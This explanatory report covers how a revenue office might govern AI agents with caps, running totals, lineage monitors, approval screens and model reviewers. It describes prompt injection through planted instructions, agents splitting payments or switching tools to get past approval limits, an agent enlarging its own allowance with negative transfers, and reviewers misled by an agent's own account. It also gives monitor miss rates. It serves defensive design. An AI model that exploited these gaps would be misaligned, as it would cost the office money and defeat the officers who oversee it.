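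*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation can be detected from the proposed call and its arguments, such as a credit of 600 dollars or an email to a prohibited address. A cumulative violation can be detected only by considering the call together with earlier events. For example, if a sixth credit has the same amount and payee as the first, a rule that checks only the current call must treat them alike.

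Permitted actions can together break a limit even when every call is checked correctly. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 on each purchase without approval and up to $250 a day in total. If it makes three $90 purchases in a day, each is under the $100 limit, but the total is $270. This can happen without an attack on the agent.

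### Keeping a running total

The usual defence is a running total. If *a* is the proposed credit and *S* is what the taxpayer has already received that day, the gateway allows the credit only if:

a ≤ 500 and S + a ≤ 1,000

The gateway caps the credits a taxpayer can receive in a day without review at 1,000 dollars. Two credits of 450 dollars go out, but a third would bring the total to 1,350, so the gateway holds it for an officer. The officer should see all three credits, because the third looks harmless by itself. The cap does not prevent every loss, since the first two credits have already gone out.

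A gateway can also send a warning before the limit is reached. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that limits what each employee spends on AI models. Under one example rule, the user gets an email at 90 per cent of the monthly allowance and loses access at 100 per cent. The same rule for credits would alert an officer about the taxpayer at 900 dollars, before the third request. New rules in that system are on by default, so that a cap isn't left inactive by mistake.

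*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses running totals to defend against prompt injection. A language model extracts any limits from the user's request, such as a maximum of three emails, and an ordinary program blocks every call that would exceed a limit. The program also counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change something, and the tokens (small pieces of text) that the model processes. It compares these counts with those from past harmless runs of similar tasks.

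On the hardest of four benchmarks, attackers achieved their goal in 38.7 per cent of attacked runs without RATION and 16.5 per cent with it. RATION also restricts the agent's tools and the values it can enter, so these figures do not show how much of the reduction came from the totals.

When an agent exceeds a threshold based on past runs, RATION holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous value to avoid repeatedly interrupting a long task. This rule would be unsafe for money because an agent could raise its own limit by continuing to try. After three holds, a cap of 1,000 dollars would rise to 3,375. RATION does not relax limits that the user stated, and an office should treat its payment caps the same way. If an officer approves the third credit, the total becomes 1,350 dollars, but the cap stays at 1,000 and the fourth credit needs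 its own approval.

A total can also fail when several calls arrive at once. Six agents that read the total before any credit has posted would all find zero. To address this, *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, reserves the most a call could use before it sends the call, then records the actual use. If the call never started, the runtime releases the reservation. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the full amount as used. Its budgets cover computing resources, but the method also suits credits. If the connection drops while the gateway is issuing a 450-dollar credit, that amount should stay in the total until staff find out what happened.

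Agents that hand work to each other raise a similar problem. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, any allowance that one agent gives another comes out of its own, so the two cannot spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative one, until the developers fixed this. A payment gateway also needs to reject negative amounts, because a "credit" of minus 450 dollars could otherwise make room under the limit for another real credit.

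### What to total over

A cap also has to specify whose credits count towards it. Each choice leaves a different gap.

| Total over | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer | Repeated credits to one person | One person with several taxpayer numbers, or small credits to many people |
| Bank account | Refunds for several taxpayers into one account | Credits that stay on the tax account, or a fraudster with many bank accounts |
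| Case | Repeated payments for one complaint | A second case about the same complaint |
| Agent | One agent that malfunctions or follows a planted instruction | Credits divided among several agents |
| Whole office | Small credits spread over many people and agents | A large sum for one person that is small beside the office's daily total |

The period a cap covers also matters. With a cap for each calendar day, an agent could issue 900 dollars just before midnight and 900 just after. A cap over any 24 hours stops this, but it still allows 900 dollars every day, or 27,000 dollars in 30 days. A yearly cap limits losses that build up slowly, but a taxpayer with several genuine claims is more likely to reach it. The office can apply several caps at once, such as 1,000 dollars a day and 3,000 dollars a year for each taxpayer, and hold a credit that would exceed any of them.

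Any choice of total fails if the records assign payments to the wrong person. Kurady and colleagues note that aliases and multiple accounts produce a false total even when the log is complete. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a broader class of calls that break a rule because of a fact that appears nowhere in the agent's conversation. For example, only the company register may show that two companies have the same owner. The paper proposes checking each action against a model of the organisation's people, records and relationships.

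A tax office could link taxpayer numbers that share an owner or a bank account and total their credits. Some links will be misleading, since an accountant may collect many clients' refunds in one account. When taxpayers share an account, the office should therefore refer the credit to an officer rather than refuse it for that reason alone.

### Totals that change after the check

A correct limit can also fail because the gateway applied it too early. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that refers an account to a manager if its losses over five years exceed $250,000. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the account is processed automatically. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but nobody repeats the check, and the insurer issues a quote without referring the account to a manager. Recalculating the total just before the action runs would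 prevent this.

Earlier steps can also lower the number that a check relies on. In another of their examples, an insurer escalates any account with at least three material exceptions to its guidelines. One account's documents contain four. One step resolves an address mismatch, another removes a claim as a duplicate, and a third classifies a discrepancy in floor area as minor. The final check counts one exception and does not escalate the account. Any one of these steps alone would have left three exceptions, and the account would still have been escalated.

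The final check should therefore recount from the original documents, just as a tax office should calculate its totals from the ledger. Recounting is possible only if earlier steps mark exceptions as resolved instead of deleting them. It works better for sums than for judgements, because if one model decided that a discrepancy was minor, a similar model may well agree. Kurady and colleagues propose a detector based on these ideas but do not test it, and their cases are illustrations.

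### Different tools that move the same money

A limit on one tool can shift payments to another. The AI company Anthropic ran an experiment in which an agent operated a small shop, and later added a second agent as chief executive. The number of discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount gives up part of the price, whereas the refunds and credits gave up all of the revenue. A fall in one kind of concession can therefore be a poor measure of how much money a business is giving away, though the experiment doesn't show that the agents were trying to get around a rule.

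In customer service, an agent can give a customer a credit, cancel a fee, or change an entitlement, for example by moving the customer to a better plan at the old price. A rule that requires approval for large refunds covers none of these.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes requiring approval by capability, meaning the kind of effect an action needs permission to have. Every tool that can give a customer something of value requires the capability "disburse value", and a person must approve any action that needs it, whatever the tool is called.

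A rule that requires approval for external emails does not cover calendar invitations, even though inviting an outsider to a meeting also sends them the meeting's details. If both tools require the same capability for sending information outside the organisation, one rule on that capability covers both.

Tallam argues that an agent then cannot split a large refund into pieces that avoid approval. This is true if every disbursement needs approval, however small. If the office exempts credits below 500 dollars, the capability still covers every relevant tool, but six credits of 450 dollars go through without approval. Sending every small credit to an officer would close the gap but take a lot of staff time, and Tallam acknowledges that too many escalations would make customer support worse.

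An office can keep one running total of the value an agent gives out across all its tools. The action registry would mark each tool that gives out value and state how to calculate the amount. Suppose a telephone company's agent gives a customer a 450-dollar credit, cancels a 400-dollar fee, and adds a year of an upgrade that costs 30 dollars a month, for a total of 1,210 dollars. Separate caps of 1,000 dollars on each tool would allow all three actions, but a shared cap of 1,000 dollars would hold the upgrade for approval.

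Some effects are hard to price. An upgrade with no end date has no fixed value, so the company must choose a period to value it over, such as 12 months. An extension of a payment deadline is worth roughly the interest the customer avoids. If the registry cannot calculate an amount, the action should go to an officer, because counting it as zero would let an agent repeat it without ever reaching the cap.

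The evidence for Tallam's proposal is limited. Tallam built the central policy engine and tested it with a simulated agent and simulated systems. The engine calculated the correct permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated chains of agents and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the sender lacked. Decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. The engine also stopped both attacks that Tallam replayed, one that read a confidential file and then sent a message outside, and one in which a helper agent exceeded its permissions.

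Tallam reports no replay of an agent that evades approval by switching tools, so the argument for capability-bound approval relies on worked examples. The paper also reports no test with a live agent or a real billing system. The method depends on staff assigning the right capability to every tool, and the paper doesn't measure how often they would fail to do so.

### Information that passes through several files

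Running totals do not help prevent information leaks, because the harm usually depends on where the data came from. In the main example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and allows it to share only the invoice totals with the external auditor. A vendor's note contains a planted instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The agent may use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable, so only the file's history reveals the violation.

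Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps this history, which they call lineage. It records the calls the agent actually makes, with their arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own account. When the agent writes a new file *z′* from files *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>k</sub>, the new file inherits the recorded ancestry of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ L(z<sub>k</sub>)

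As a precaution, the monitor keeps every source in the new file's record, even though the file may contain nothing from one of them. Judging this request by ancestry alone would be too strict, because a table containing only totals also descends from the raw rows. The monitor has to compare how the agent derived the file with the user's instruction.

Before a consequential action, the monitor returns one of three verdicts: "unknown" if the history is incomplete, "violation" if the history is complete and the action's combined effect would break the user's policy, and "allowed" otherwise. In the tests, the gate blocked both unknown cases and violations. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a live system could send the unknown cases to a reviewer and state which evidence is missing.

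They tested the monitor separately from their user study of the approval screen, using 24 pairs of attack and harmless tasks not used during development. The tasks covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Of 120 points where an agent was about to commit a violation, the monitor detected 107 (89.2 per cent), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 95.0 per cent of local violations but 86.2 per cent of cumulative ones. At 120 harmless points, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

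In a related test, two small language models carried out the tasks with and without the gate:

| Model | Gate | Runs with an unsafe effect, under attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Off | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | On | 6 of 120 (5.0%) | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

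With the gate, each model completed four fewer harmless tasks, and a typical check took 24 milliseconds. The monitor needed the history to detect cumulative violations. Its detection rate fell from 86.2 to 60.0 per cent without the links between files, and to 20.0 per cent without any record of earlier events. Without the user's instruction, it detected 37.5 per cent and raised three times as many false alerts. A general warning that a file is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for a rule about who may receive which information.

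The figures probably overstate how well the monitor would work in an office. The 120 violations are five scripted variants of each of 24 attacks, so they are not 120 independent cases. When Hossain and colleagues adapted the attacks to the monitor, its detection rate for cumulative violations fell to 75.0 per cent.

Tallam uses a simpler rule for the same risk. Once an agent has read confidential material, it cannot send anything outside the organisation for the rest of the session. This rule doesn't require a record of individual files, but it would block the totals that the user wanted the auditor to have. It could also miss an agent that writes the file in one session and sends it in another, unless the restriction follows the file. An office could use the session rule for agents that rarely need to write to outsiders and reserve lineage tracking for those that do so every day.

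### Effects that leave no record

Both totals and lineage depend on complete records. When Hossain and colleagues removed some of the monitor's information, its detection of cumulative violations fell to 63.8 per cent. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell, to 76.7 per cent, because the gate blocked unknown cases.

Ordinary use of office software can cause such gaps. An external service may change data without reporting it, and an agent's memory may carry figures from one case to another. An employee might download a file and upload a copy under a new name. The office can reduce these gaps by giving agents only tools that report their effects, and by treating a file with no recorded history as unknown.

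Even a complete record may not be enough if the gateway checks each release separately. Suppose an office is allowed to publish total tax arrears for groups of taxpayers but not for individuals. It gives a researcher the total for ten businesses, $52,000, and later the total for nine of them, $40,000. Both releases comply with a rule that allows only totals, but the researcher can subtract to find that the tenth business owes $12,000. To prevent this, the gateway has to compare each new release with what the same recipient already has.

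### Legitimate bulk work

Caps can also stop work that the office wants done. Suppose a court rules that a 60-dollar fee was unlawful, and the office has to credit it to 4,000 taxpayers. No taxpayer comes near the personal cap. But if the office allows its agents 20,000 dollars a day in total, the gateway would stop the agents after 333 credits that day.

Raising the general cap for the day would let the batch through, but mistakes and planted instructions could use the extra allowance too. Having an officer approve the whole batch as one action with its own allowance is safer. The approval would cover 240,000 dollars, list the 4,000 taxpayers, allow one 60-dollar credit for each, and expire on a fixed date. Other credits would still count towards the ordinary cap.

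Limits based on past behaviour hold up unusual work in the same way. RATION sets each threshold so that 95 per cent of past harmless runs fall within it. If new work resembles the old, about one legitimate run in 20 will exceed any given threshold, and the share may be much higher in a busy filing season. An office should test a new cap on last year's records, including the busiest weeks, and count how many genuine payments it would have held.

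An office-wide cap also lets an attacker stop payments. Someone who triggers hundreds of small credits early in the morning can use up the day's allowance and leave everyone else waiting. The gateway should hold later requests for an officer to review instead of refusing them, and the office should keep enough staff free to release urgent ones.

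## Do reviewers catch wrong actions, and can a model replace them?

When a gateway holds an action for approval, safety depends on the person who reads the request. The money threshold for the revenue office assumed, for illustration, that an officer catches 70 per cent of wrong actions. In studies from 2026, people caught about 5 to 76 per cent of bad requests, depending partly on what the screen showed and how many prompts they had already answered. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model do much of the reviewing in their coding products, and Anthropic reports that its model catches far more than people do.

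### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen helps people notice violations. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice trials, each volunteer approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set.

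The ordinary prompt gave a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third, the plain log, also showed the user's original instruction and every earlier step in chronological order. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. It quoted the user's restriction, listed the exact pending action, and stated the combined effect in a short passage above the buttons.

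In the invoice example, that passage states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. It does not call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to check the action against the restriction. Links lead to the recorded steps behind the statement.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Correct decisions | Median time | Workload score |
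|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 68.3% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 73.3% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Plain log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 77.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Consent ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 80.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means the volunteers found the task more demanding.

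Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the ordinary prompt and the plain log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the ledger, which presents the same facts in a different arrangement. After adjusting for the type of task, its length, the order of the trials, and differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so rearranging the facts may have had no effect. The researchers did not publish an analysis plan before collecting the data, and they call the results exploratory.

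The evidence that the ledger saves time over the log is a little stronger. Volunteers using the ledger decided about 5.4 seconds faster, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. They also answered 81.7 per cent of questions about the situation correctly, against 76.7 per cent with the log, though that difference is uncertain too.

Reviewers with more information also refused more legitimate requests, 17 of 120 with the ledger compared with 10 with the ordinary prompt. In a benefits office, some of those refusals would deny people payments they were entitled to.

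The ledger did not help in the most complex cases, where a violation depended on several linked steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement compresses such a chain too much, and suggest showing the steps or a small diagram.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a live system, the statements would come from the monitor that tracks each file's history, and a reviewer might trust one that is confident but wrong. Hossain and colleagues propose testing this with deliberately wrong statements. Half of the requests were bad, which is also unlike office work. An officer who sees one bad refund in 50 has much more reason to expect that the next one is fine.

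### The effect on the money threshold

Review is worthwhile when the amount at stake exceeds c / (p·d), where d is the share of wrong actions that reviewers catch. Reviewers caught 45.0 per cent of wrong actions with the ordinary prompt and 75.8 per cent with the ledger. If a review still costs 3 dollars (c) and the agent is still wrong 2 per cent of the time (p), the threshold is about 333 dollars with the ordinary prompt and 198 dollars with the ledger. The office could therefore justify reviewing 250-dollar refunds only with the ledger.

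This calculation ignores the extra reading time. If the whole 3 dollars paid for reading, a review with the ledger would cost about 6.10 dollars and the threshold would rise to about 403. But 16 seconds of an officer's time costs far less than 3 dollars, so most of that money must pay for something other than reading, and the true threshold should be much closer to 198.

Wrong refusals matter more. If each costs 20 dollars, as in the earlier example, the review thresholds rise to about 515 dollars for the ordinary prompt and 381 dollars for the ledger. The ledger is still better, but the office would review fewer small refunds than under the simple formula.

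### Approval fatigue

Volunteers who make 12 decisions in a 20-minute session have little time to get bored. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a user's computer, answer many more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in an earlier account by the company.

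A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. However, the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than commands, or they may disagree with plans more often.

To test reviewers' attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

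If reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of errors, the revenue office's threshold for reviewing refunds would be about 1,100 dollars. If they caught 5 per cent, it would be 3,000 dollars. A tired reviewer would therefore cost more than they saved on most refunds.

Office reviewers may do better than these figures suggest. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects, whereas an officer who signs a penalty is accountable for it. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product. However, the dangerous request came after a run of routine ones, and in that respect the test is closer to office work than Hossain and colleagues' study is.

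Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit, so an office should not treat it as evidence that a lower approval level is safe.

Vague approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, with some reports counted in both groups. For example, a prompt may show the command that starts a script but not what the script does.

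Asking less often does not necessarily make people more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on each action individually and let through about 40 per cent of the seven. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. That group let through about 60 per cent, although its members saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.

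The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted. This is a reason for an office to have the gateway block forbidden actions outright. For example, if the office never accepts refunds to unverified bank accounts, the gateway should block them instead of relying on an officer to remember the rule.

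*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that managers keep reviewers alert by rotating staff between tasks, having them do some work without AI, and tracking how a reviewer's acceptance rate changes with fatigue. An office could also track what share of the known errors it slips into the queue the reviewer catches, and end a reviewing session when that share starts to fall.

### How often a person checks, and what it costs

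In many automated systems, no person reviews the model's output. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public workflows that use language models on n8n, a platform for connecting business software with little programming. Only 167 (2.78 per cent) had a path that required a person to act after the model and before an external action, such as sending a message.

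In 1,592 workflows (26.52 per cent), the model's output could reach an external action with no check that the researchers could detect. Another 2,509 put ordinary program logic in between, such as a condition or a test of the output's format. Most of the rest had no path from the model to an external action. Of the workflows with such a path, about 3.9 per cent included a person.

These are public templates, so a company may add an approval step before using one. Many of the actions may not need approval, since the category includes posting a note to a team's own chat. The researchers looked only at the designs, not at running workflows. Even so, anyone who copies a typical template for a payment process will have to add an approval step.

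Published descriptions of agent systems are also often vague about approval. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. Of these, 37 made clear how the system recorded its actions, but only six made clear where a person or rule could stop an action. Four made clear whether the person or system checking the result was independent of the agent. The systems may have controls that the sources do not describe, but a buyer cannot assume they do.

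Cost is one reason to leave out the human reviewer. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that oversight accounts for 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer service agent. Pan's warning against wide approval rules relies on this estimate. Oversight is expensive partly because specialists in risk or the relevant business area often do the reviewing.

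McKinsey would expect experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of runs when agents handle the opening of customer accounts. If costs were split as they are in customer service, one review would cost roughly 14 to 38 times as much as the computing for one run. A cheaper model would then save little compared with sending experts fewer cases or making each review quicker.

Oversight can still be affordable. In McKinsey's illustrative account-opening process, two to four teams oversee five to seven agents, and the total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30. These are McKinsey's own estimates, and it advises companies on such projects, so an office should measure its review times before relying on them.

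### Replacing the reviewer with a model

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have built model reviewers for coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that first applies simple rules, which let the agent read files and edit files within the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, go to a separate model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.

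The first of the review's two stages is a quick check that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the same material again with more careful reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. The second stage also let through some dangerous actions, raising the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

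The 17 per cent miss rate represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) did not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands. Its reviewer examines only requests to go beyond those limits. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of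 those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or that otherwise need approval |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results |
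| Dangerous actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases; 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks | 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach; 0.7% of artificial prompt injections |
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Repeated refusals | The user takes over after three in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

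These rates do not show which reviewer is better, because each company used its own cases and its own definition of a dangerous action. Trębacz and colleagues report that the miss rate in the prompt injection test rose to 9.8 per cent when they included destructive deletions and data tampering. They consider most of the extra missed actions too minor to block.

In its study with paid testers, Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands that the testers reviewed. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89 per cent), while the testers blocked 143. The 937 included 800 that testers had approved and all but six of the 143 they had blocked.

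Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, about 5 per cent, well below their overall rate of 13.6 per cent. Using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, which shows how little a tired person adds behind a good model check. The commands that the model missed may have been harder to recognise as dangerous.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. A model judged which actions were seriously harmful, and users who choose auto mode may do different work.

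Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with artificial cases, and Anthropic used the results to reduce the miss rate on those attacks from 12 to 7 per cent. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models running auto mode, and none succeeded. Without the reviewer, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent, so most of that protection came from the models themselves.

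In the same evaluation, attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, so the second figure may be out of date.

Model review does not always work better than human review. In Yan's study, about 46 per cent of overreaching actions went ahead in a third group that used automated review, slightly more than when people approved each action. Yan also cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases of overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

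### What the model reviewer should read

A reviewer that reads the agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier, and the reviewer may accept that claim without checking that the user gave approval. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's messages from what the reviewer sees, and the reviewer judges the attempted action based on the action itself and what the user wrote.

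It removes tool results too, because they may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on cases of overreach when it was given the agent's messages and the tool results. It had the fewest misses when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

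OpenAI's *Auto-review* says its reviewer sees the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. This can help the reviewer check facts. If an agent proposes to cancel a particular job, for example, Anthropic's reviewer, which does not see tool results, cannot tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or invented it. But the agent, or text planted by an attacker, can influence what OpenAI's reviewer reads. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which people or automated tests misled the reviewer into approving commands, but do not attribute them to this design.

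Who writes the description of an action strongly affects whether a reviewer catches an attack. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) had 15 language models act as approvers. The share of attacks the models caught rose from 30 to 98 per cent when the gateway wrote the approval card, but they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

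A gateway in a tax office can avoid much of this trade-off because the office has a system of record. The gateway can give the reviewer the proposed refund, the ledger entries and the rule that applies, without the agent's summary or the taxpayer's letter. If the decision depends on the letter, as with an excuse for late payment, the reviewer has to read untrusted text. The office should then treat a model's approval as advice to an officer.

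Requests that pass between agents need their own check. In the revenue department example, a planted sentence looked like a routine instruction once another agent had repeated it. Anthropic's reviewer checks a task before one agent delegates it to another, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

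### Whether a model can replace the officer

The coding results do not transfer directly to refunds and penalties. In a coding tool, the user usually decides what the agent may do, so a reviewer can treat an explicit request as permission. In a tax office, the person asking may be the taxpayer, whose request for a refund does not authorize the agent to pay it. A model reviewer there would have to use the case system and the office's rules to determine what the agent may do.

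Auto mode also checks for a different kind of error. It looks for actions that destroy data, leak information or exceed the user's request. A penalty against the wrong company does none of these things, and a reviewer can catch it only by checking the facts of the case. None of the published miss rates measures how often such mistakes get through.

A model can still be useful for actions that nobody would otherwise review beforehand. Suppose a check costs 5 cents and catches only 30 per cent of wrong refunds, and the agent is still wrong 2 per cent of the time. The check then pays for itself on refunds above about 8 dollars. The revenue office could run it on refunds from 8 to 200 dollars and send the ones it flags to an officer. Checking a random sample of the refunds it passes would show what it misses.

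According to OpenAI, applications built with its API do not automatically include auto-review, so the office would have to build it itself. OpenAI recommends giving a separate reviewer the exact action and only the context it needs.

Both companies limit their claims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review cannot guarantee security and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it acknowledged in an earlier account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. If a statute requires a supervisor's approval, even a model with a perfect record would not satisfy it.

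### Should a person always be involved?

US officials disagreed about keeping people involved in agents' work at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said that the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support. He would let agents do the work and report back, giving them few privileges and monitoring them continuously.

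Phogat's position is strongest when a wrong action harms someone who cannot easily undo it. A person can notice that a case is unusual, and someone has to answer for the decision. But the studies of fatigue suggest that a human reviewer won't necessarily be paying attention.

A rough calculation illustrates Rojas's concern about staffing. If a gateway held 10,000 actions a day and each took 33.2 seconds to review, as with the ledger, officers would spend about 92 hours a day reviewing them. Fifteen officers could do that in about six hours each, but each would decide more than 650 cases a day. If the office limited each officer to 50 decisions a day because attention falls after that, it would need 200 officers.

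His alternative works for small refunds that the office can recover, but reporting an action afterward is too late for a disclosure or a letter that starts an appeal period.

Shi and DiFranzo also argue that constantly approving actions makes people careless, and recommend placing checks before actions that are consequential, hard to reverse, very uncertain, or likely to affect someone other than the user. At the revenue office, an officer would review every penalty that needs judgement, with the full evidence on screen and a queue short enough to leave time to read it. Rules, model checks and later sampling could cover the small refunds. An employee also needs to be able to stop the agent at once, which Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal called a "kill switch" at the same event.
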